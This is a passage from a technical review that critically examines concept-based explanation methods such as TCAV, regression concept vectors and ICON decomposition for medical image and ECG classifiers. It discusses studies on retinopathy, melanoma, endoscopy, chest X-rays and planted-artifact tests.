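The rule also counts a reversal if any one network gives a significant opposite result, but counts a replication only if all five networks agree. Training more networks can therefore only make reversals more likely and replications less likely. In each of the four reversals, at least two networks contradicted the original result, so none depends on a single odd network. If the rule required three contradicting networks, two reversals would remain, although the paper mentions only one.

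### Differences between layers also change with retraining

To examine disagreement between layers, one can use the published results for each seed to count how many of the three concepts in each network had a significant positive influence at one layer and a significant negative influence at another.

| Network | Concepts with conflicting depths |
|---|---|
| Seed 42 (original) | 3 of 3 |
| Seed 123 | 2 of 3 |
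| Seed 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Seed 999 | 1 of 3 |
| Seed 2024 | 1 of 3 |

The original network had a conflict for every concept and the network with seed 7 had none, although the architecture, data and analysis were the same. In the original network, for example, irregular timing counted for atrial fibrillation at the early depth and against it at the middle depth. With seed 7, its influence was positive at all three depths, which suggests that the reversal in the original network was not due to what early and middle layers generally do.

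The mathematical results on consistency apply to all five networks, so they can explain why conflicts are possible but not why only some of the networks have them. Retraining the ImageNet network used by Nicolson and colleagues might also give a different share of conflicts, which limits the conclusions that their layer consistency scores support.

These counts include only the direction and significance of the effects, not their size, so some reversals may be small, such as a change from 0.55 to 0.45. After the fourth block, which is the final depth, the network averages over time and passes the result to its classification stage. If that stage is a single linear step, the results at the final depth are shares of CAVs, not of ECG windows, but the reversals at the early and middle depths would remain.

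When a TCAV score reverses after retraining, both scores may be correct, because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A hospital uses one particular network, so a developer might reasonably argue that only that network's score matters. But the developer could not then apply the score to an updated version or present it as a general fact about how such networks detect the disease. Jennah and colleagues report accuracy only for the original network, so it is unclear whether the other four performed equally well.

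The study covers one small network, one database and five training runs, which is enough to show that reversals happen but not how often. It analyses ECG signals rather than images and appeared in a general computing journal of modest standing, so it needs independent replication.

No comparable study of medical images appears to exist, although there may be a little-known one. Developers of skin-lesion or X-ray classifiers could run one without collecting new patient data. They would need to retrain the network with several random seeds, keep the probe set fixed, and publish each concept's score at every layer for every network.

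## Concept scores in published medical imaging studies

Researchers have applied concept scores to retinal photographs, tissue slides, skin lesions and endoscopy images, and most checked the results against what doctors look for. This tests whether an explanation fits medical knowledge (clinical plausibility), not whether it correctly describes what the network does (faithfulness). If a network diagnoses melanoma from the ruler beside the lesion, a faithful explanation would fail the plausibility test, while the false explanation that the network responds to irregular streaks would pass.

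### Diabetic retinopathy

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades retinal photographs from level 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to level 4 (the most advanced stage, in which new blood vessels grow). *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists the concepts they tested for level 4: scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the eye, new vessels with fibrous tissue, and venous beading, in which veins look like strings of beads. Kim and colleagues expected venous beading to be irrelevant, and it had a low score, while the other three concepts had high scores.

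At level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, which fits the grading criteria. A second category of aneurysms, which doctors associate with level 2, also had a high score at level 1. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and suggested that the score could help experts understand this error.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked its TCAV scores for diabetic retinopathy against diagnostic criteria and discussed them with one medical expert. This is a weak test because the paper counted both outcomes in TCAV's favour. It took a match at level 4 to mean that the network had learned the right signs, and a mismatch at level 1 to mean that TCAV had found a fault in the network. The level 1 result is more interesting because it connects a score to a known error. A stronger test would be to check whether the network's predictions were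 most sensitive to the level 2 concept for the eyes it misgraded.

The medical criteria are also less clear-cut than the comparison suggests. Laser scars show that a patient has been treated for advanced disease, so a network that relies on them may do badly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Venous beading is a recognised sign of level 3 (severe) retinopathy, and many level 4 eyes also have it, so a low score for it at level 4 is not obviously correct.

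Another difficulty is that damaged retinas usually show several findings at once. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, computed CAVs for six findings, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and new vessels, with 20 negative sets for each. As concept images, they compared whole photographs with photographs in which they masked everything around the finding. A whole photograph labelled "haemorrhage" may also contain exudates and new vessels, and a CAV can pick up all of them. Masking removes the other findings but produces images unlike those used to train the network. If the negatives have masks of a different shape or size, the CAV may also detect the mask.

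### Continuous measures in tissue slides

TCAV treats a concept as present or absent, but many clinical findings are matters of degree. For example, pathologists grade breast cancer partly by how large and irregular the cell nuclei are. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced TCAV's classifier with a regression. They applied this method to a convolutional network that detects breast tumour tissue, and also to tasks involving retinopathy and handwritten digits.

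The analyst first measures the concept in about 30 images or more. For nuclei, this means outlining them and then computing their area in pixels and several descriptions of their texture, such as contrast. The regression concept vector (RCV) $v_c$ is the direction along which the measure increases in a layer's activations:

$$c(x) = v_c \cdot a_l(x) + \text{error}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the measured value for image $x$. The analyst scales $v_c$ to length 1, then computes sensitivities and TCAV scores as usual. A positive sensitivity means that the tumour score rises when the activations move in the direction of larger nuclei.

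With so few images, the regression can easily fit noise. Graziani and colleagues first average each channel over all positions, which reduces a layer with a 14-by-14 grid and 512 channels to 512 activations. This also prevents the vector from depending on where in the image the nuclei are. But 512 weights are still enough to reproduce 30 measurements exactly, even if someone replaces the measurements with random numbers. They therefore add a penalty on large weights:

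$$v_c = \arg\min_v \ \sum_x \big(c(x) - v \cdot a_l(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \|v\|^2$$

The penalty makes the fit depend less on individual images, and testing the regression on held-out images can show whether the layer encodes the measure.

*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review by Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), describes an RCV study that found most of the relevant features, such as area and contrast, in the early layers. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that simple properties are easy to decode in early layers and objects only in later ones. Another review, *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), names contrast and correlation, both measures of texture, as the most relevant concepts for the classification. The two lists may differ because the first describes where a regression can recover a measure and the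 second describes how strongly the output responds to it.

Singh and colleagues also mention a mammography study in which the important concepts varied less across the layers of SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, than across those of a simpler network. They attribute SqueezeNet's better performance to this. A comparison of two networks is not enough to support that explanation, because the networks differ in many other ways that could affect accuracy.

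*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* describes a cardiac classifier that its developers tested with TCAV at a single fully connected layer of 64 units. In that test, the most relevant biomarkers were the rates at which the heart's ventricles eject blood and refill. These are sensible measures of heart function, but testing one layer can't show whether the ranking would differ at another.

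Graziani and colleagues conclude that their explanations agree with clinicians' guidelines. However, they took many of their concepts from those guidelines, and an analysis that tests only nuclear size and texture can't show that a network responds to the stain or the scanner. As a partial remedy, they suggest including measures that should have no influence, such as colour.

### Melanoma: an analysis that seemed to succeed

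Nicolson and colleagues questioned whether clinical CAVs represent the concepts in their labels. They started from a 2023 study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which Yan and colleagues used CAVs at a single layer. That study's images were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, to separate melanoma from other lesions. The model reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen other lesion 91% of the time.

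The concept images came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts labelled structures such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. These labels gave 12 clinical concepts. Nicolson and colleagues added three possible confounders, which they labelled by hand: dark corners from a circular aperture, dark rectangular borders, and rulers. They used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs per concept.

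With random negatives, the clinical CAVs were 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50% if the two sets are equal in size. One reason may be that many random skin lesions have irregular pigment, whereas few random ImageNet photographs show stripes. If 40% of the negatives contain the concept, even a perfect detector would reach only 80%. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to lesions labeled "absent", which raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. CAVs for confounders reached 80 to 90%, probably because a ruler is visually simpler than an irregular streak.

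The TCAV scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers, with either set of negatives. Irregular structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores for confounders, such as rulers and dark corners, were often not significant. Nicolson and colleagues initially describe these results as some evidence that the network works much as human experts do and does not depend on the confounders.

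They then compared the CAVs. Regular and irregular versions of a structure have opposite clinical meanings, so they expected those CAVs to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less similar to each other than to the CAVs for other concepts. With "absent" negatives, however, the opposed concepts were often the most similar pair. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

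Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. One set was too inaccurate, and the other probably did not represent the named concepts. The scores were consistent across layers, but they may have reflected something other than irregularity.

### How shared negatives affect a CAV

The likely cause is that the opposed concepts share their negatives. The effect is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of means. Let $m_I$, $m_R$ and $m_0$ be the mean activations for lesions with irregular, regular and absent streaks. The two CAVs are

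$$v_I = m_I - m_0 = p + r, \qquad v_R = m_R - m_0 = p - r$$

$$\text{where} \quad p = \frac{m_I + m_R}{2} - m_0, \qquad r = \frac{m_I - m_R}{2}$$

The vector $p$ separates lesions with any streaks from lesions without them, and $r$ separates irregular streaks from regular ones. Both CAVs contain $p$, and their similarity is positive whenever $p$ is longer than $r$.

Suppose $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 0.5)$, and the gradient of the melanoma score is (0.4, −0.2) for every melanoma image. The sensitivity to "irregular streaks" is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the sensitivity to "regular streaks" is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. But a change from regular to irregular streaks moves the activations by $2r = (0, 1)$ and lowers the melanoma score by 0.2. Irregularity therefore counts as evidence against melanoma in this network, even though "irregular streaks" has the highest possible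 TCAV score. If other layers also respond mainly to the presence of streaks, their TCAV scores will be misleading in the same way.

This split is only approximate for the linear classifiers that Nicolson and colleagues trained. A similarity of 0.11 is also small, and it is not necessarily an error, since regular and irregular blood vessels have something in common. The low accuracies are a separate reason for doubt. Still, the label "irregular" implies a contrast with regular structures that these CAVs do not isolate. Using lesions with regular streaks as the negatives for irregular ones would give a CAV along $r$ alone.

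That would not remove every problem. The scores looked much the same with either set of negatives, even though many of the CAVs trained with random negatives were barely better than chance. One possible explanation is that the CAVs partly encode the diagnosis. Dermatologists look for irregular structures because they are more common in melanomas, so the positive images would contain more melanomas than the negatives. Nearly every layer of an accurate melanoma network would give such a CAV a high score for melanoma. Jennah and colleagues' control for the ECG network, which trained CAVs only on examples without the diagnosis, could also test this explanation on skin lesions.

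### Dark borders and rulers

The CAVs for the confounders were more accurate, but their scores were still hard to interpret. The largest entries of the "dark borders" CAV were at the top of the image, which suggested that the example photographs mostly had borders there. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the probe images horizontally and vertically and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved for all three confounders, and more scores became significant. The "dark borders" CAV still weighted the top of the image more heavily at most layers, however. The new scores gave weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

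The score for "ruler" was above the null score at layer 3.4 and below it at layer 4.2. The accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than 1%, so accuracy was no basis for preferring either layer. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether rulers affect the melanoma predictions.

Layer 4.2 is the last block in the usual naming of ResNet-50's layers. A score there would be a share of CAVs instead of a share of images. Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers elsewhere, so they may have taken the activations from inside the block.

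Developers need to know whether a network's predictions depend on rulers in the photographs, because marks around a lesion can change a diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which surgical skin markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores and lowered its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Editing rulers into or out of photographs and comparing the predictions would test this dependence more directly than TCAV at any layer.

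### The negatives in *E-TCAV*'s skin-lesion test

*E-TCAV* also tests melanoma networks with concepts from derm7pt, and its negative examples raise the same concern. Its eight concepts are the regular and irregular versions of pigment network, streaks, dots and globules, and pigmentation. All eight share one negative set, made up of images labeled "absent" for at least one of these structures. An image without streaks may still have an irregular pigment network, so the negative set can contain positive examples of the concepts it is supposed to lack.

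The SignalCAVs in this test are differences of means, so all eight subtract the same kind of average. Such vectors resemble each other even if the concept labels are meaningless. If an analyst draws two positive sets at random and subtracts the mean of the same 70 negatives from each, the two vectors have an expected similarity of roughly

$$\frac{1/70}{1/70 + 1/70} = 0.5$$

for positive sets of 70 images and a layer with many activations. The sampling error of the shared negatives appears in both vectors and does not cancel.

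*E-TCAV* reports high agreement between layers for skin lesions, but if a shared component dominates the eight CAVs, the test repeatedly measures the agreement of one mixed direction rather than of eight separate clinical concepts. Shared negative examples can't fully explain the high agreement, because SVMs trained on the same concepts agreed less. They could still contribute, since a difference of means contains the shared component in full, whereas an SVM depends mostly on the images near its boundary.

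The raw scores could show how serious the problem is. If regular and irregular streaks have nearly the same score at every layer, the scores probably reflect the presence of streaks or something else that distinguishes the negative pool. Opposite scores would suggest that the CAVs capture the clinical distinction, which would make the agreement between layers more impressive.

### Skin-lesion classifiers with a known answer

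Researchers don't know what rule an ordinary melanoma or ImageNet network uses, so they can't check TCAV scores against it. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by training classifiers to detect a single structure, such as pigment network. A faithful explanation should rank that structure first.

The researchers paired images that had high values of the target structure with images that had low values. Both images in a pair had the same melanoma label and similar values for six other structures, so the classifier had little else to learn from. For each of four structures, they trained three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer, then ran TCAV at two layers. A classifier passed if, in at least six of eight settings, its target had the highest mean score and that score differed significantly from those of random CAVs.

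TCAV found the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 classifiers and in none of the four transformer classifiers. The ResNet-50 result is encouraging, but the three networks for each structure share their training images, so they are not independent tests.

In the same study, however, Rahman and colleagues found that classifiers differing only in their random seed produced concept rankings with an average pairwise correlation of 0.32. They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical value for networks trained on the real labels, well above the 25% limit they had set in advance. TCAV ignores the size of sensitivities, so a network whose output barely responds to anything can still produce extreme scores.

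TCAV can pass this test for the wrong reason, as an earlier version showed. Rahman and colleagues had trained a classifier to separate images with high and low values for blue-whitish veil, a hazy area on some melanomas. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV still identified veil as the target. Rahman and colleagues call this pass circular because they had used the same labels to select both the training images and the concept images. A CAV labelled "veil" therefore captured the same vascular structures that the classifier had probably learned.

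The structure labels came from another neural network, not from dermatologists. Recognising one structure is simpler than diagnosing melanoma, so the success rate may be lower for a diagnostic network.

### Polyps and instruments in the gut

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared TCAV with other explanation methods and then changed the images. They trained a ResNet-152 to classify endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 95.3% on held-out images and 88.0% on 100 images from other datasets.

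They tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" only at the last convolutional layer, using 20 pairs of positive and negative sets with 45 images in each set. To separate the two concepts, they included instruments in 20 of the 45 images in both the positive and negative sets for "polyp", and did the same with polyps in the sets for "instrument". This balancing addresses the kind of entanglement that affected the melanoma study.

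For "polyp", every CAV gave a score of 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class. Storås and colleagues say this is expected because every abnormal test image contained a polyp and no normal one did. But each CAV can give only 0 or 1 at this layer, whatever the images, so the score for the abnormal class would have been 1 on images without polyps too. The result does show that all 20 polyp CAVs pointed towards "abnormal", which is plausible for a network trained with polyps as one of its abnormal findings. The 0 for "normal" adds little information, because training pushes the weights of two competing classes in opposite directions.

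"Instrument" was not significant for either class. This also seemed right, since doctors use instruments in healthy and diseased patients alike.

However, another method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), gave a different result. CRP produces a heat map for an individual channel and calculates how much that channel contributes to a prediction. Storås and colleagues chose channels with large weights in the instrument CAVs and found that these contributed to "normal" predictions. They then cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into images that had none.

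| Images | Accuracy before pasting | Accuracy after pasting |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Normal | 94.9% | 96.7% |

Pasting instruments into the images raised the share of abnormal images that the network missed from 5.7% to 21.7%. Storås and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to instruments and that TCAV failed to detect this. A pasted instrument might also have covered a polyp or introduced an unnatural edge, so pasting in patches of healthy tissue of the same shape would be a useful control. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence about the network's behaviour than a non-significant TCAV score.

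TCAV may have missed the effect for several reasons. Storås and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier may have estimated the concept's direction poorly. They also found that instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with "abnormal", so the single label "instrument" may have combined opposite influences. The significance test was also weak, since a simple sign test on 20 CAVs would reach significance only if at least 15 agreed.

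### What doctors' ratings measure

Storås and colleagues also sent the explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. These were their overall impressions:

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, an ordinary heat map | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP heat maps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |

One doctor liked how the TCAV plots summarised many values, and another found them too sparse. A third wondered whether the scores would stay accurate with more concepts. One participant thought explanations were more useful to scientists and did not want any during a procedure. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods are not ready for clinical use but can help developers.

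The doctors generally found that the TCAV scores matched their expectations, although the pasting experiment contradicted the result for instruments. The CRP heat maps, which had prompted that experiment, received fewer positive ratings. Five opinions are too few to rank the methods, but the case shows that an explanation can satisfy specialists and still fail to reveal a fault in the network.

Singh and colleagues warn that experts may prefer explanations that fit their expectations over those that reflect the model. They still want expert ratings to be a critical part of development, because doctors are more likely to trust explanations they find reasonable. Ratings can show whether doctors understand an explanation and would use it. But if the explanation is wrong, doctors' trust in it makes the error harder to notice.

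Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) provide another comparison with expert judgement, using chest X-rays. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, they trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise five chest conditions and healthy scans. They explained its predictions with heat maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP alter parts of an image and measure the effect on the output. The study did not include TCAV.

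Rafferty and colleagues used 921 X-rays to measure how much of the area radiologists marked as diseased fell within the pixels that heat maps highlighted most. The heat maps often missed the diseased area and agreed poorly with each other. A radiologist with more than ten years of experience then rated explanations for 40 scans with cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most of the heat maps scored 0. Some highlighted clear areas of lung or regions outside the lungs.

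If the network had learned to use a mark at the edge of the X-ray, a faithful heat map would highlight that mark and score 0, so these results do not show that the maps misdescribed the network. The disagreement between methods is better evidence of a problem, because three maps that highlight different pixels are unlikely to describe the same network equally well. The ratings for healthy scans are harder to interpret because it is unclear which pixels a heat map should highlight when there is no disease.

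Rafferty and colleagues propose a different kind of model, XpertXAI, which predicts 17 clinical concepts, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart", and passes them to a decision tree that makes the diagnosis. A radiologist helped choose the concepts. Its explanation for each scan is the two concepts with the highest predicted values. The radiologist in the rating study judged these explanations fully relevant for all the healthy scans and most of the scans with cancer.

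The comparison favours XpertXAI, because its explanations use radiologists' vocabulary and the heat maps contain no words. The figures for XCBs, a rival model that learns its own concepts, also need checking. Rafferty and colleagues report a precision of 0.588, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 score of 0.799 at identifying clinical concepts, but that precision and recall allow an F1 score of at most 0.72, unless they averaged the three measures in different ways.

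XpertXAI has an advantage over TCAV because its diagnosis can depend on the image only through the concept predictions. However, the part that predicts "mass" could still rely on something else in the X-ray. The two highest-valued concepts also may not be the ones the decision tree used. Printing the tree's path for each diagnosis would accurately show how the tree got from the concept predictions to the diagnosis, and a radiologist could then judge whether that path is clinically plausible.

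## Tests with deliberately planted errors

Nobody knows which faults an ordinary network has, so a medical expert can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but not whether it would have revealed a fault. Some researchers therefore create a fault by inserting an artifact, such as a hospital tag, into the training images of one class, so that the network learns to rely on it. They also train a matching network that does not rely on the artifact, then check whether the explanations distinguish the two networks.

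Tests with planted errors serve validation better than plausibility checks do. Evidence that a system is safe has little value if an unsafe system would have produced the same evidence. A high TCAV score for irregular streaks may satisfy a dermatologist, but it supports a melanoma classifier only if classifiers that depend on something else tend to get different scores. Planted errors let researchers measure that difference.

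Kim and colleagues also planted artifacts when they printed captions on photographs of cabs and cucumbers. The people who judged the heat maps in that study knew that the caption might matter, but a hospital that buys a classifier may not know which artifact to suspect.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used three datasets: hand radiographs, which the network sorts into five stages of bone age; knee radiographs, which it grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds.

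They used three artifacts: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In each faulty network, one artifact marked one class. For example, every hand radiograph from the pre-puberty class might carry the tag. To confirm that a network had learned the link, they calculated a spurious score:

$$P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \ \big|\ \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artifact $c$, $x + c$ is the same image with the artifact added, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $j$ is the class that the artifact marked in training. The score is the share of images predicted as another class that switch to class $j$ when the artifact is added. A network counted as faulty if this share exceeded 85%, and as sound if it stayed below 10% for every artifact and class.

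The TCAV tests used the hand X-rays and the dog images. For the hand X-rays, the clinical concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to estimate bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist labelled the concept images, and Adebayo and colleagues trained 100 CAVs per concept. They used activations from all hidden layers but reported a single set of scores, so the results don't show whether the scores differed between layers.

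When the artifact was one of the tested concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. A comparison of only the ordinary concepts found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks for any artifact. An analyst who tested only the wrist and finger joints would have had no warning that the network relied on the hospital tag.

The evidence on false alarms is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV rarely attributes a prediction to an artifact that the network does not use. But they measured false alarms by comparing TCAV's explanations for sound and faulty networks on images with the artifact, and they found no significant difference. By their own definition, similar explanations in this comparison mean more false alarms.

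Heat maps had a more obvious problem with false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the network did not use it. For images of hands with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for faulty networks, depending on the method, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound ones.

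### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to act as the last check before a dog-breed classifier went into use. Participants saw the network's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them had been warned about possible artifacts. These are the median ratings:

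| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works reliably for someone who does not know what to look for.

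The medians allow a slightly more favorable interpretation. People with TCAV scores rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, with or without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which was enough to turn doubt about the faulty network into rejection. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this interpretation, and the participants were working with images of dogs, not radiographs. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before.

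### Why TCAV cannot find a fault that nobody has named

A small example shows why the scores for ordinary concepts can stay the same. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the maturity of the wrist ($a_1$) and one for the hospital tag ($a_2$). In the sound network, the class score is $a_1$. In the faulty one it is $a_1 + 5a_2$, so the tag has five times as much influence as the wrist, but the wrist's own influence is unchanged.

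The CAV for the wrist is (1, 0). Its sensitivity is 1 in both networks, and it would still be 1 if the weight of the tag rose to 500. Only a CAV with a component along the second axis can detect the fault, and the analyst gets one by collecting images of tags. A wrist CAV could have such a component by accident if tags appeared more often in the wrist images than in the negatives. The wrist score might then change, but the analyst couldn't tell from the score that the tag was the cause.

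Nicolson and colleagues could test "ruler" in their melanoma study because rulers are visible in the photographs and they thought to label them. Testing many candidate concepts helps, but it also produces false positives. Of 100 concepts with no influence, about five would pass a significance test at 0.05 by chance.

Automatic concept discovery is meant to work without named concepts. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues ran its segmentation step on images with artifacts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

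TCAV may not be the best test even for a named confounder. An analyst who has enough examples of a tag to train a CAV can usually paste the tag into other images and count how many predictions change. This count is the spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues used as the ground truth. TCAV is more useful for confounders that are hard to add to an image, such as the type of scanner.

### Can a trained classifier see what people miss?

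Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain signs of a fault that people fail to see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks and generated explanations from all of them. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then labeled explanations from the remaining 60 networks as faulty or sound. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this task, and guessing would give 0.5.

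They tested this on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artifact.

| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

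All the scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a faulty network almost perfectly from heat maps of images that had no artifact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in these maps. This result challenges one part of the earlier study, which had inferred that the explanations gave little warning of a fault because they looked similar.

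The classifier does not solve the problem of unknown faults. The imagined user does not know about the artifact, but the classifier learned from 70 networks that all had the artifact it later had to detect. A hospital in the same position would need dozens of networks with a fault it does not know about. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes and then test it on noise.

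Concept explanations also did worst in five of the six comparisons. Cardozo and colleagues used a method that reads concept labels from a network's activations, rather than TCAV, so their figures describe the decoding of concepts, not the network's sensitivity to them. However, they judged each explanation separately. An auditor could combine thousands from the same network and might reach a more accurate verdict.

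### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

TCAV examines each concept separately, so entanglement between concepts can distort its results. If a network relies on a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income in the test data, income may look important too. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) address this in *ICON decomposition* by analysing all the concepts together. They measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis.

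The analysis needs a set of images outside the training data, with labels for every concept. It then takes four steps:

1. The analyst records the layer's activations for every image and rescales each activation, each concept and the diagnosis to the same variance.
2. A statistical method called partial least squares finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% to the relationship.
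3. Within each pair, a regression adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones have not already explained.
4. The analyst adds up each concept's credit over all pairs and divides it by the layer's total variance.

The resulting shares satisfy

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma_l^2 = 1$$

where $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share for concept $c_k$, the diagnosis counts as one of the concepts, and $\sigma_l^2$ is the share at layer $l$ that nothing on the list explains.

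Suppose a layer has a single activation that encodes only sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Tested separately, sex explains 100% of the variance and income explains 0.6², or 36%. ICON starts with sex, which leaves 0% for income. If the analyst forgets to include sex, income gets 36% and the remaining 64% is unexplained. This large remainder can alert the analyst to a missing concept, although it could also come from a concept that the layer encodes non-linearly.

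The order of the regression can mislead when a network uses two correlated concepts. If the activation is the sum of two concepts with a correlation of 0.6, either alone explains 80% of its variance. The regression attributes 80% to the concept with a slightly larger weight in the sample and 20% to the other, even though the network uses both equally. Rane and colleagues chose this rule because it reduces false alarms when an analyst screens many concepts.

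### What comparable scores mean

An ICON share is always a fraction of one layer's total variance, whereas a TCAV score is a share of images at some layers and a share of CAVs at others. ICON also scores measurements such as age on the same scale as yes-or-no concepts.

ICON's shares have no sign, so they can't show whether a concept counts for or against a diagnosis. ICON therefore can't produce opposite results for two layers, as TCAV can. A large share in a middle layer also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because activations count towards the share even if they never affect the output.

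Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through the layers to the final output. At the output, ICON is close to an ordinary regression of the network's predictions on the labels, which an auditor could run without access to the layers.

In a simulation with 90 networks and known answers, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods at the internal layers, but a standard regression measure did slightly better at the output. On an error scale from 0 to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 at the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. An error of 0.34 still means about a third of the importance went to the wrong concepts. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours ICON over CAVs, because the correct answers were themselves shares of variance.

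### ICON on skin-cancer networks

Rane and colleagues inserted the outline of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the outline from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 points. They measured each network's reliance on the outline by the accuracy it lost when they removed the outline from its test images. This loss rose from 0.2 percentage points in the 10% network to 7.0 points in the 90% network.

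ICON's result rose with it. At the output, the lens's share of the explained variance rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the most affected one. The difference was already clear in the 40% network, where the lens accounted for only about 1.3 points of accuracy.

The lens had a visible share in the early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network because it was present in the test images. That share faded in the last few layers of the clean network but stayed large up to the output in the 40% network. Here the difference between early and late layers identifies the clean network, and a method that forced all layers to agree would have hidden it.

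Rane and colleagues then checked for false alarms by analysing the clean network with test sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. With ICON, the lens's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. With a linear classifier that decoded the lens from the activations, its share was as high as 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, the timestamp's share was about 9% with SignalCAVs and ranged from 0.5% to 11% with ordinary CAVs, depending on the test set.

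Two details make this comparison less decisive. First, Rane and colleagues rescaled TCAV scores so that 0 and 1 both mean maximum importance and 0.5 means none. In the layer just before the output, a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1, so any concept would look as important as possible there. Second, they assume that a network cannot depend on an artifact that was absent from its training data. This is likely but not certain, since a dark ring around a lesion might change a prediction even if the network never saw one in training. Adebayo and colleagues checked this assumption by adding the artifact and counting how many predictions changed, and Rane and colleagues could easily have done the same.

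### ICON on brain scans

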